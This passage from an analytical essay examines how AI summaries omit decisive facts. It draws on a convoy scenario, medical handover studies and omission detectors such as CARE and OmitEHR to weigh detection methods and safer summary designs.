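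A similar problem may arise when people edit a machine's draft. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a study in which resident physicians changed a smaller share of AI-written discharge summaries than of others. Senior physicians who reviewed the finished notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. The residents may have trusted the polished text too much, or the AI drafts may have contained more errors.

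### Accounts from exercises

Military exercises are more realistic than most of these experiments but rarely include a comparison group. Three officers of the 101st Airborne Division describe an exercise at Fort Polk for the Modern War Institute. Their brigade staff used AI tools throughout its planning and produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each. One tool turned a plans officer's 20-minute talk into a draft order in half an hour. Another extracted the brigade's tasks and deadlines from the division's order, and the staff sent its first warning to the battalions within an hour.

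Beyond these observations, the officers claim that the brigade worked much faster than most others would have, and that the tool was less prone to error than people scanning the order by hand. Both claims are plausible, but the officers give no figures for brigades working without AI and no count of errors by either method.

Their list of AI errors is more informative. It includes wrong unit names, phase lines in reverse order, invented names for control measures and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat the AI's output as already checked. Unlike the readers of the report on the Chinese ship, they knew that a machine had written what they were reading.

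Every error on the list was visible in the text, and the officers mention no omissions. There may have been none, or the staff may have missed them, because finding a missing task usually means going back to the division's order, which the tool was supposed to save them from scanning by hand.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, give a less favorable account of two exercises for Army officers in July 2025. In a Pacific wargame, a team asked Donovan, a system running GPT-4o, for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players noticed this only after thirty minutes, and even then one replied that "the machine said it was okay."

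This is the closest field account to the missing bridge, because the team started from a plausible text that left out a decisive consideration. The players took three times as long to notice the omission as the convoy commander has to decide. Wilcox and Metcalf say the machine fixated the team on a bad plan and nearly made it lose the game. They may be right, but a team without AI might also have started from a flawed plan and stuck to it.

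In the other exercise, officers drafted an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. None of their proposals dealt with Taiwan, and the model did not bring it up either. Wilcox and Metcalf report that neither the scenario nor the officers' papers mentioned Taiwan, so the model did not omit a fact from its sources. The exercise suggests that a model working from the same papers as the staff may miss the same issues. Wilcox and Metcalf draw the broader conclusion that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent, but a single exercise with one older model cannot support that claim.

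Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". Their article opens with a fictional scene in which an AI system pressures a colonel to open fire. Much of the rest argues for a philosophy of command, and readers should judge it as argument.

### The untested link

The convoy goes wrong only if several things happen on the same night. The engineers report the bridge closed, the summary leaves the report out, and the commander does not recover the missing fact by asking or checking. If a commander who knew of the closure would always take another road, then

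P(wrong route) = P(closure reported) × P(summary omits it) × P(commander does not recover it)

Suppose, as before, that the engineers report a closure one night in five and that the summary omits one such report in ten. The product of the first two factors is then 0.02, so the summary omits a reported closure on two nights in a hundred. If commanders never recover the missing fact, the convoy takes the wrong road on all of those nights. If they miss it 41 percent of the time, as often as Skitka's students missed events that their aid did not announce, the convoy takes the wrong road on about 0.8 nights in a hundred.

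Researchers have measured omission rates for many kinds of summary, but no published experiment seems to have removed a decisive fact from a language model's summary, given the summary to people with a time limit and recorded what they decided. BT-45 omitted facts that mattered, but nobody controlled which ones. In the trial with the 44 physicians, the researchers planted errors in advice rather than removing facts from a summary.

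*Remembered as Brief* (2026) came closest to testing how people decide from machine summaries written by current models, but it used a model in place of a human reader. GPT-6 Luna played a person without expert knowledge, read an answer that might lack critical information and stated a plan. With ordinary answers, 20 percent of its plans were harmful or uninformed. Under the six other conditions, which included answers of only a few words, the rate was 20 to 23 percent, and only the highest rate differed significantly from that for ordinary answers.

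That is mildly reassuring, but the paper explains why it may not apply to people. The model filled the gaps from its own knowledge, which would not include last night's report on a bridge. In 86 to 99 percent of cases, its answer was also that it would check first. A model can give that answer without doing the check, whereas a commander has to find time to do it. The paper concludes that "human readers are the open question".

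The Stanford trial of summaries of hospital stays offers some evidence about human readers. TechTarget reports that physicians could identify the omissions on review, and that the omissions "did not alter immediate management decisions". Some concerned routine plans for stable conditions, while others concerned diagnostic uncertainty or competing diagnoses, which sound more serious. But like the trial's omission rate, this finding covers only the omissions that physicians noticed.

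A direct test would not be hard to design. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) already has much of the necessary structure. Its participants weighed a proposal about contaminated water using documents of varying relevance and reliability, and the researchers varied how much time they had and when they could use a language model. For the convoy, three groups of officers could each get the same sixty reports and ten minutes to decide. The first group would also get a summary that mentions the closed bridge, the second would get the same summary without that line, and the third would get no summary. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of the omission, and comparing the last two would show whether a flawed summary is still better than none.

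If 10 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second sent the trucks to the bridge, a test with about 32 officers in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the second figure were only 20 percent, the test would need about 200 in each group. That many officers would be hard to recruit. Each officer could instead make many decisions, as the neonatal staff did, but the omissions would have to be rare, or the officers would learn to look for them.

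## How omissions are detected and measured

An officer can check the statements in the commander's summary by taking its twelve or so facts one at a time and looking for a report that supports each. To find omissions, the officer has to go through all 300 facts in the sixty reports, decide which of them matter to a convoy of heavy trucks, and see whether the summary covers those. The work of checking statements is proportional to the length of the summary, while finding omissions takes work proportional to the length of the source and also requires judging which facts matter.

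The cost of automated checking shows the same asymmetry. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to check medical summaries for both kinds of fault and estimated the provider's charges. The table totals their figures per document.

| Source | Mean sentences in source | Checking the summary's statements | Checking for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 7.9 | 0.1 cents | 0.2 cents |
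| Conversations between doctors and patients | 52.0 | 0.8 cents | 2.3 cents |
| Records of a hospital stay | 115.3 | 0.8 cents | 6.5 cents |
| Biomedical research articles | 169.3 | 1.0 cents | 14.9 cents |
| All notes from an admission | 358.5 | 6.6 cents | 78.8 cents |

Most of the extra cost comes from judging importance. For all the notes from an admission, this cost 71.9 cents, while checking whether the summary covered each sentence cost 6.9 cents.

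This difference probably explains part of the imbalance in research. Reiter searched two leading conferences from 2025. ACL gave 96 hits for hallucination and none for omission, and EMNLP had 64 papers on hallucination and one on omission. In a copy of the field's main archive from early 2024, the ratio was only about five to one, so the imbalance seems to have grown. These counts are crude, because a paper on omissions may call them failures of completeness or coverage. Reiter plausibly suggests that omissions get less attention because they are harder to detect and many researchers prefer "low-hanging fruit". That preference doesn't match the danger very well. In a study Reiter cites, language models gave advice on 100 real medical cases, and in 23 percent of them the models gave responses that could cause serious harm. Omissions accounted for 76 percent of those responses.

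### Scoring against human summaries

The Pyramid method, an early approach that Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, uses human summaries to determine in advance which facts matter most. Several people summarize the same source. Judges break these summaries into separate facts and weight each fact by the number of people who included it. A machine summary's score is the total weight of its facts, divided by the highest total that a summary with the same number of facts could reach.

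Suppose four officers each summarize the sixty reports. All four include the closed bridge and an enemy patrol, three include a shelled checkpoint, and two include the weather. A machine summary that includes the patrol, the checkpoint and the weather gets 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 points. The three facts that the most officers included would get 4 + 4 + 3 = 11, so the summary scores 82 percent.

The summary gets a respectable score even though it would send the convoy to a closed bridge. The weights show that every officer thought the bridge essential, so a headquarters should check both the score and which heavily weighted facts are missing.

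Reiter notes that people first applied the method by hand and that later researchers automated it. Both versions require human summaries of the same source. Nobody has those when an urgent decision has to be made, and if the headquarters did have one, the commander could read it instead of the machine summary. The method is therefore mainly useful for testing a summarizer before anyone relies on it.

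Several recent detectors work without a human-written summary of the source document. EmbedKDECheck and COVERAGE-TRACE measure only coverage, while OmitEHR and CARE also estimate salience.

### Gaps in the summary's vocabulary

*Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) presents EmbedKDECheck, software designed for French hospitals, where privacy rules often make it impractical to send records to an outside company's model. The software converts each word of the source and the summary into a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. It then finds words in the source whose lists are not close to any in the summary.

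It does this by estimating how densely the summary's words fill each part of the map:

f(x) = (1/n) × [K(x − x₁) + K(x − x₂) + … + K(x − xₙ)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the positions of the summary's n words, and K is a bell-shaped curve that peaks at zero. The density f(x) is high when many summary words lie close to x. To score a source word, the software divides the lowest density at any summary word by the density at the source word. A score above 1 means the source word lies in an emptier region than any summary word. The summary's overall score is the highest score of any source word.

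In an example from Oukelmoun and colleagues, a report mentions a hepatectomy (removal of part of the liver) with no infection afterwards, but the summary mentions only that the patient had surgery. "Hepatectomy" and "infection" both fall in sparse regions, so the software can show the reader which words triggered the alert.

To test the method, the team had GPT-4 write 674 artificial surgical reports based on real ones, then summarize each report twice, once in full and once after the team had removed about half of its sentences. EmbedKDECheck distinguished the two kinds of summary with an F1 of 0.91. GPT-4 scored 0.80 with each of two prompts for finding omissions, because it also flagged many of the complete summaries. EmbedKDECheck needed far less computing power and ran on an ordinary laptop processor, which would suit a command post with a poor connection.

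But it is much easier to notice that half a report is missing than that a mention of one bridge is missing. The team removed so much because smaller cuts often left out nothing important. The method also doesn't measure how important a detail is, so an unusual word in a weather report could raise the score as much as a closed bridge. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts, which gives them similar numbers, so a summary containing "bridge open" might seem to cover a report containing "bridge closed".

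### Changing a fact in the source

COVERAGE-TRACE, by Karkehabadi and colleagues, tests whether a summary depends on a particular fact in the source. It uses a language model to calculate how likely the summary is, given the source. It then changes only that fact and recalculates the likelihood of the same summary.

For a summary S of T tokens and a source X, the measure is the average log-probability per token:

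ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

If X′ is the source with the changed fact, the effect of the change is

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

In the convoy case, the software would change "closed to heavy vehicles" to "open to heavy vehicles" in the engineers' report. This change makes a summary containing "bridge closed to trucks" much less likely, so Δ is large. A summary that leaves out the bridge should be about as likely as before, so a small Δ suggests an omission.

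The team tested this on 80 pairs of summaries taken from a collection of meeting transcripts. In one pair, the complete summary stated that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well, and the other replaced the fraction with "a large share". The results are given as AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen summary with an omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

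When the team averaged the effects of up to three different changes to each fact, the AUROC ranged from 0.764 to 0.825, depending on which of four small models calculated the likelihoods. The best method that only compared texts reached 0.640. An English version of EmbedKDECheck scored 0.501, which is no better than guessing. The team made this version themselves and tested it on meetings rather than surgery, so the comparison is not quite fair, but the result supports the suspicion that EmbedKDECheck cannot find single missing facts.

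COVERAGE-TRACE partly responds to wording rather than meaning. With one change per fact, its AUROC was 0.713 to 0.779. When the team subtracted the effect of rewording the source without changing its meaning, the range fell to 0.591 to 0.624. In one case, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" reversed the ranking of the two summaries. The method did best on quantities (0.888 with one of the models) and less well on the reasons for decisions (0.719), though each group had only 20 to 24 pairs.

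A more basic limitation for urgent use is that somebody must first choose which fact to test. An officer who has found the engineers' report and knows that it matters can add the bridge to the briefing without running the test. COVERAGE-TRACE seems more useful for testing a summarizer beforehand, using a list of facts that its summaries must include. Even then, the headquarters needs access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers.

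### Salience learned from old summaries

OmitEHR, by Lin and colleagues, uses the small model that learned from clinicians' past summaries to estimate how likely a clinician would be to include each source sentence. It then searches for omissions in three steps:

1. Score every sentence in the patient's notes for salience.
2. Keep the K sentences with the highest scores. The team used K = 100.
3. Have a language model check whether the machine summary covers each of these, and list those it does not cover at all.

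In symbols, the suspected omissions in a summary B of a record S are

O(B) = TopK(S) ∩ {s : coverage(s, B) = 0}

The language model does not have to judge the importance of the whole record, so the cost of using it does not rise with the record's length. Checking one summary took 17.7 to 19.5 seconds on average and cost 3 to 13 cents. Having a language model judge every sentence took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long and cost about six times as much.

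The clinicians' review also favored OmitEHR. The two clinicians did not know which method had produced which list. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 of OmitEHR's ten suspected omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 of the ten from the version in which GPT-5-mini judged salience. Counting only those that both confirmed, the averages were 2.8 and 0.7. When the clinicians rejected a suspected omission, it was usually because the information was unimportant, and less often because the summary already covered it.

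These figures may be somewhat too high. Every suspicion came with a short machine-written explanation of its background, and the lists included no deliberately unimportant items to test whether the clinicians were agreeing too easily. The advantage over GPT-5-mini is also less clear in another test, where the two methods were about equally good at ranking 300 sentences that clinicians had labeled.

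Nobody knows how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because finding out would have required clinicians to read about 580 sentences per admission. The software checks only the 100 highest-ranked sentences against the summary, and these include only about 52 percent of the sentences whose content was reflected in a clinician's summary. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the average admission has more than 200 such sentences. But if the only sentence about an allergy ranks 101st, the software never checks whether the summary mentions the allergy.

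A model trained on past summaries may well rank the most important sentence low if nothing like it has come up before. If a year of summaries for light trucks seldom mentioned load limits, a model trained on them would rank the engineers' report low on the first night that heavy trucks used the road. Such a model also learns to overlook information that people habitually leave out. Emergency doctors often failed to mention low blood pressure when they handed patients over, and if their written summaries have the same gap, a detector trained on them will give low blood pressure little weight.

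A headquarters could lower this risk by increasing K, though this would take some extra time and money. It could also send every sentence about certain subjects, such as bridges, to the coverage check regardless of rank. As a related improvement, Lin and colleagues suggest giving the salience model information about who is asking and why.

### Setting two thresholds at once

CARE, by Bedi and colleagues, lets a hospital choose in advance how many omissions the detector may miss. GPT-5-mini judges every source sentence five times for importance and five times for coverage. CARE averages these judgments into two scores between 0 and 1: how important the sentence is and how likely the summary is to omit it. It shows the clinician the sentence if the importance score is at least the threshold τ and the omission score is at least the threshold γ.

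The difficulty is choosing τ and γ. If they are low, the clinician has to read almost everything, and if they are high, CARE hides real omissions. The team measures the harm of hiding them with a loss, calculated for each document:

L = (true omissions that CARE does not show) / (all true omissions)

If a summary has 20 true omissions and CARE shows 18 of them, the loss is 0.10. A summary with no omissions has a loss of zero.

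CARE sets the thresholds with a calibration set, a sample of documents in which GPT-5 has already labeled the true omissions. It considers 441 pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, from the pair that shows everything toward stricter ones. For each pair, it tests whether the calibration documents give strong enough evidence that the average loss is no more than 15 percent. It stops at the first pair that fails. From the pairs that passed, it picks the one that gives clinicians the least to read.

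The result is a guarantee of the form

P(average loss ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.05 in the main tests. In words, the procedure has at least a 95 percent chance of choosing thresholds that hide no more than 15 percent of omissions on average, as long as new documents resemble the calibration set.

The calibration set can be as small as 19 documents. If the thresholds failed completely on 15 percent of documents and worked perfectly on the rest, the chance of seeing no failure in 18 documents would be 0.85¹⁸, or 5.4 percent, which is too high for a 95 percent guarantee. With 19 documents, it falls to 4.6 percent. With fewer than 19, CARE shows the clinician the entire source. The team found that calibrating on 50 to 100 documents made the reading load nearly as low as with the full calibration set.

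CARE has to set its importance and coverage thresholds together. Suppose the importance threshold keeps 88 of 100 true omissions, a loss of 12 percent. If a coverage filter added afterward wrongly treats 15 of those 88 as covered, only 73 remain and the loss is 27 percent. When the team tried adding the filter afterward, the average loss rose to between 19 and 50 percent, depending on the kind of document.

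In a favorable example from the team, a patient with heart failure talked to his doctor after an emergency visit, and the summary left out two details that GPT-5 classified as important. One was the doctor's statement that the patient had no vision problems. CARE showed six of the conversation's 38 turns, and these included both omitted details.

### What the guarantee leaves open

CARE met its target on all five kinds of document, but the target is an average over many documents, so a clinician can infer little from that result about the one summary they are reading.

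| Source | Average share of omissions hidden | Documents with at least one hidden | Share of source shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 2.0% | 2.6% | 26.4% |
| Conversations between doctors and patients | 5.7% | 11.9% | 29.3% |
| Records of a hospital stay | 10.4% | 63.0% | 62.0% |
| Biomedical research articles | 7.4% | 55.9% | 72.2% |
| All notes from an admission | 9.1% | 93.6% | 65.7% |

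For the notes of a whole admission, CARE showed about nine in ten omissions on average but still missed at least one in almost every document. That may be acceptable when the omissions are about equally important. But a convoy commander needs one particular fact, and a high average doesn't help if that fact is among the omissions CARE missed.

The guarantee also doesn't cover each type of omission separately, so CARE could hide every omitted load limit and still meet its target. Bedi and colleagues point out that the loss could give more weight to dangerous omissions, but they didn't do this because nobody had established suitable weights for their documents. An army might find it easier to set these weights, since commanders already list the information they consider critical.

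The labels are another weak point, because CARE limits only how many of the omissions labeled by GPT-5 it hides, and GPT-5 may miss some. Two clinicians therefore labeled a small sample. For records of hospital stays, their labels gave a loss of just under 10 percent, well within the target. For conversations, one clinician's labels gave 6.7 percent and the other's 21.0 percent. These numbers are imprecise because the sample included only 15 conversations, but they show that the guarantee depends on agreement about what counts as an omission. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini also come from the same developer, so they may miss the same things, and the calibration would not reveal this.

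New documents may not resemble the calibration set either. An army that calibrated CARE on documents from a quiet month would lose the formal guarantee once an offensive began. But when the team used thresholds from one kind of medical document on another, the average loss stayed within 15 percent in 19 of 20 combinations and reached 15.5 percent in the other, partly because the thresholds were cautious to begin with.

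### CARE in use

In a test of CARE, three clinicians completed 75 reviews of conversations and hospital stays, 37 with its flags and 38 without. They marked important source content that the summary lacked, then edited the summary. Without CARE, the clinicians found 50.4 percent of the true omissions. With it, 79.0 percent were either marked by the clinician or flagged by CARE. The reviews took no longer with CARE, averaging 11.3 minutes compared with 11.4 without it.

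But the 79.0 percent includes omissions that CARE flagged and the clinician did not mark. With CARE, the clinicians' own marks covered 60.3 percent of the omissions, ten points more than without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The clinicians marked only about half of the sentences that CARE flagged. They were right to ignore many of the others, since by GPT-5's labels fewer than one flag in five was a true omission, though the clinicians' own marks were no more precise than the flags.

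The edited summaries are the most important evidence, because they are what the next reader would get. When GPT-5 checked 70 of them, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points, with or without CARE. So the flags showed clinicians more omissions, but there is no sign that more of the missing facts reached the final text.

The study had only three clinicians, all of them co-authors of the CARE paper, and they used an earlier version of the flags. One found 70 percent of the omissions without help and 71 percent with it, while another went from 20 to 33 percent. CARE may therefore help weaker reviewers more, but three people are too few to establish that.

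### A guarantee on the summary itself

CARE checks a summary after a model has written it. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, instead apply a guarantee while making the summary. Their method gives each source sentence an importance score and copies every sentence above a threshold. As with CARE, a set of labeled examples determines the threshold. If B is the share of the important sentences that the summary keeps, the guarantee is

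P(B ≥ β) ≥ 1 − α

With β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, at least 80 summaries in 100 should keep at least 80 percent of the important sentences.

This form of guarantee suits a commander better than CARE's, because a commander can learn little about any single night from an average share. With β = 1 and α = 0.1, the summary would keep everything important on at least nine nights in ten, though the commander still couldn't know whether tonight's summary was complete. Different readers can also label the examples differently, so a doctor and a hospital administrator could each get a threshold for their own needs, as could a truck convoy and a helicopter crew.

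The method's drawback is that its summaries are long. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best-performing model for scoring importance on earnings calls. Using its scores, at β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, the method could remove 37 percent of the sentences from those calls, 49 percent from customer-service chats and only 14 percent from conversations between doctors and patients. The sixty reports would still take more than twelve minutes to read if they were shortened by half.

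A language model can shorten the extract by rewriting it, but the guarantee then no longer applies. Kuwahara and colleagues tested this on earnings calls, aiming for 80 percent of summaries to keep a set share of the important information. When they only told GPT-4o mini what share to keep, 55 to 70 percent of its summaries did so. When it rewrote an extract that already contained the important sentences, many more of its summaries kept enough, and they were about as short. Separating the choice of facts from the writing seems worthwhile even without a formal guarantee.

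Bedi and colleagues adapted the method to detect omissions, but their version assessed only whether a source sentence was important, not whether the summary covered it. It therefore had to show every important sentence, including those the summary already covered. For doctor-patient conversations, it showed 57 percent of the source, compared with 29 percent for CARE.

### What a commander has time to read

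The commander's reading time is much scarcer than machine time. A detector that takes 20 seconds could run before the commander opens the summary, and slower ones could run while reports are still coming in.

CARE's results for hospital stays give a rough idea of the trade-off. The last column multiplies each share by 25 minutes, the time it would take to read all sixty reports.

| How the thresholds were set | Share of source shown | Average share of omissions hidden | Reading time for the convoy |
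|---|---|---|---|
| CARE, with its guarantee | 62.0% | 10.4% | 15.5 minutes |
| Both fixed at 0.5, no guarantee | 50.9% | 18.6% | 12.7 minutes |
| Set for the best F1, no guarantee | 26.0% | 40.3% | 6.5 minutes |

Only the last option fits into ten minutes, and it fails to show two in five omissions. The commander's reports are also far more compressed than these hospital records, which could make the trade-off worse. At this length, CARE's guarantee is more useful to someone with an hour, such as a staff officer who prepares the briefing.

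A short ranked list like OmitEHR's is more practical. Ten sentences of 20 words take about 50 seconds to read, and in the hospital test more than half of such sentences were real omissions. The list comes with no guarantee, but a commander who would otherwise read only the summary loses little by spending a minute on it.

The greater risk is that a commander takes a bridge's absence from the detector's list as proof that the bridge is open. When the summary mentions no closure on the convoy's road, there is still a 2.4 percent chance that the engineers reported one. If the detector catches half of the closure reports that the summarizer drops, and it lists no closure either, the chance falls to 1.2 percent. If the detector undervalues load limits just as the summarizer did, and so misses the same reports, the chance stays at 2.4 percent. The students in Skitka's simulator paid less attention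 to their gauges when an aid was also monitoring them, and a detector could have the same effect on officers.

All four detectors compare the summary with the source they receive. If the engineers' report arrived too late to be in that source, EmbedKDECheck finds no gap, COVERAGE-TRACE has no fact to change, and OmitEHR and CARE have no sentence to score.

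## Safer summaries and the choice to act or check

A note that reads "engineers' 05:10 report not included" would alert the commander to a gap that none of the detectors could find. Several other simple measures make omissions visible. All of them take reading or staff time, and researchers have properly tested very few.

### Fields that need an answer

The simplest measure is a form with fixed headings. The headquarters decides beforehand what every route summary has to cover, perhaps starting from the commander's critical information requirements. The software prints every heading, even if it finds no answer.

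| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Enemy contact | None since 22:00 (patrol reports) |
| Road surface | Dry at 03:30 (patrol) |
| Bridge load limits | Not stated in the reports read |
| Fords | Not stated in the reports read |

The summary would look complete without the third row, which shows the commander what is still unknown and whom to ask. Reading all eight ten-word fields takes about 20 seconds.

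The software can also fill in each field separately. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes how a team of nurses and programmers did this for several hospitals in Taiwan. They divided the handover document into sections and wrote a separate instruction for each. If one instruction covers only bridges, a long account of enemy contact cannot take up the space meant for them. But the model may have to process the reports again for every field.

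A form can still contain wrong entries. A model might give an answer when there is nothing to report, as the search tool did in the German military experiment. It might also print "not stated" when a report did mention the bridge, so the commander should read "not stated" as a reason to ask, and never as a sign that the bridge is open. The form also misses dangers that nobody foresaw, as any fixed list does.

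### The I-PASS trial

The best evidence that structure prevents harm comes from handovers between people. I-PASS, a format doctors use to hand patients over to the next shift, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver, in which the arriving doctor repeats the main points back. Some written fields also needed an entry even when there was nothing to report. For example, reviewers counted a to-do list as present only if it listed tasks or said there were none.

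*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports a trial of I-PASS covering 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada that train pediatricians. Researchers measured errors for six months, introduced the program over the next six, and then measured again for six months at the same time of year as the first period. Research nurses searched records and incident reports for possible errors, and two physicians classified each one without knowing which period it came from.

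| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm from care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from care that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Medical errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent. Doctors included each of the fourteen key items more often, yet spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before. The last row of the table shows that the rate of unpreventable harm barely changed, which supports the result because better handovers should not reduce that kind of harm.

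The trial had no separate control group, however, so other changes during the year may have contributed. The nurses who searched for errors knew whether the program had started. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, although handovers improved at all nine. Medication errors, the largest group, hardly fell.

The program also included a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-playing, a computer course, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from the format. A headquarters that adopts the headings without the training might benefit much less.

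Later results are more mixed. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 handovers and found that eight of nine key items had improved 18 months after the program began. Readmissions and complications did not change significantly. *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* cites a systematic review that found possible safety benefits from structured handovers, with low certainty for SBAR, another widely used format. Structured handovers reliably record more facts, but the evidence that they prevent harm is weaker and rests heavily on the 2014 trial.

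### When a machine fills in the form

Emergency staff at NYU Langone tested GPT-4 summaries in the I-PASS format on 50 patients in early 2024. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025) reports a median quality of 4 out of 5 and safety concerns for three patients (6 percent). Staff noted omissions of drugs, laboratory results and other essential details six times. They disagreed with the summaries' descriptions of a patient's stability, vital signs or tests eight times.

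The format may have encouraged some of those disagreements. Its first heading is for how ill the patient is, so the model has to make a judgment even if no note contains one. The staff handing over the patients rated the summaries. They knew the patients and could spot omissions, but the doctors who would have relied on the summaries did not rate them.

A template did not prevent serious omissions in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* either. The template used the hospital's own headings rather than I-PASS. In 8.7 percent of the ratings of the generated notes, physicians judged that missing information could cause harm at the second most serious of five levels. None of the ratings of physician-written notes reached that level. The model was a small version of Llama 2 that could take in only 4,096 tokens, so a current system should do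 better.

A larger comparison found a similar weakness in discharge summaries. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries from April 2025 without knowing which summary in each pair came from a machine. The machine's summaries were about as correct as the physicians' and more concise, but less complete. Their median completeness score was 4.5 out of 5, compared with 5 for the physicians' summaries.

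Unlike the I-PASS trial, none of these studies measured harm to patients. A randomized trial at the University of Pennsylvania will not measure it either. According to its registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), the trial was to enroll 90 senior doctors and give some of them AI drafts of their handovers. Its main outcome is the time they spend writing. The doctors who take over the patients also rate the handovers, but the entry lists no count of missing facts or medical errors.

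### Showing what the summary rests on

The Pennsylvania tool shows why readers need a list of sources the model did not read. The model receives only the latest progress note and specialists' notes from the past 72 hours. If an allergy appears only in an older note, the model cannot include it. A line such as "older notes not read" would warn the next doctor.

The software should write the list of unread reports itself, because it has an exact record of the files it sent to the model. It also needs a list of expected senders, since a report that never arrived leaves no file. A line such as "Nothing from the engineers since 22:00" would cover a report they made only by voice. If forty reports go unread every night, officers will soon ignore the list, so the software should group the reports by sender.

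*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends that medical summaries name their source documents and dates, separate recorded facts from the machine's interpretation, and let readers verify high-risk items. This is sensible advice, but nobody seems to have tested whether a list of unread sources changes what people decide.

The evidence for linked quotations is slightly better and comes from the pilot of the heart-failure system. Each line of the summary includes a report number and the words it relies on, so a simple program can confirm that those exact words appear in the report. The drawback is that the summary is longer.

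Readers can't follow a link from a line that the summary left out, but the software can list the reports that no line cites. In the convoy's case, "46 reports not cited, including 1 from engineers" takes about two seconds to read. It narrows sixty reports to one worth opening, though the commander still has to open that report to learn that the bridge is closed.

Conflicting reports need similar care. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) had 13 students play a game in which they fetched items and messages for five "patients" in different rooms. After ten minutes, each student wrote a handover for an imagined successor. The researchers also had an accurate log of the players' movements and deliveries, but it did not record conversations.

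Their system split the handover and the log into separate facts, labeled each with its source, looked for contradictions, and then had GPT-4.1-mini write a new handover. The researchers estimated how much effort the false statements in each version would waste. The median was 46 units with this system, 136 for the students' own handovers, and 180 when GPT-4.1-mini wrote a handover directly from the same two sources.

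A newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did about as well without the extra steps as with them, so the steps may matter most to a headquarters that has to run a small model on its own computers. The experiment shows that tracking sources can reduce errors with a weaker model. It did not test whether readers make better decisions when they can see contradictions, because the finished handovers did not show readers the source labels or the contradictions, and nobody continued the game from them.

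A summary should give the scale behind a probability word as well as the exact word. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent. On the NATO scale used in the German experiment, it means 60 to 90 percent. In the earlier convoy example, the convoy should cross the ford only if the chance of success is above 70 percent. The middle of NATO's range is 75 percent, which favors the ford, while the middle of the American range is 67.5 percent, which favors the long road. A summarizer that copies "likely" from an American report into a NATO briefing could therefore reverse the decision. Writing "likely (US scale, 55–80%)" adds three words and prevents this.

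### Sending critical facts separately

Some facts are important enough to bypass the summary. Hospital laboratory staff already telephone a clinician about dangerously abnormal results instead of only entering them in the chart. Similarly, a headquarters could have its software send the commander any engineers' report of a closed bridge, word for word.

The commander then misses the closure only if both routes fail. If the summary chain loses the report 27.1 percent of the time, as in the three-relay example, and the separate alert independently fails 10 percent of the time, both fail about 2.7 percent of the time. The failures are less independent if both routes depend on the same inbox, since a report that arrives too late for one may be too late for the other.

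The emergency handoff system with the small Llama 2 model partly used this idea. Fixed rules copied laboratory results, vital signs and medications into the note, and the model wrote only the narrative sections. The study did not compare this design with one in which the model wrote the whole note, so the benefit of copying is unknown.

The main danger is too many alerts. If every unit can mark its report as critical, most eventually will, and the commander will again have sixty reports to read. Restricting alerts to a short list of facts, such as closed bridges and suspected mines, would limit this problem. Officers would also have to remember that the absence of an alert proves little. Skitka's students failed to do this even after training.

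### A second look

A useful second check has to include the source reports, and several people can share the reading. Three officers who take twenty reports each can read all sixty in just over eight minutes. Each officer needs a specific question, such as "Does anything here stop a heavy truck?" This takes three people away from other work, and they could miss a pattern that appears only when someone reads the reports together.

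Reviewing a draft can also use up much of the time it was supposed to save. TechTarget reports that physicians in the Stanford trial saved an average of 2.9 minutes per discharge summary, which was not statistically significant. Nearly a third of them thought they were saving more than 15 minutes. Reviewers can also leave errors in a polished draft, as the residents at NYU Langone did. A commander should therefore ask whether somebody reviewed the summary and what they compared it with.

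A different model can check a summary more quickly, especially if it lists missing facts instead of scoring the summary. Lin and colleagues report that OmitEHR, the omission detector for hospital records, found at least one omission that both reviewing clinicians confirmed in 24 of 25 admissions, compared with 12 for the method that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance. The two performed about equally well when clinicians looked only at the first item on each list, so a headquarters that shows its commander a single warning would lose OmitEHR's advantage.

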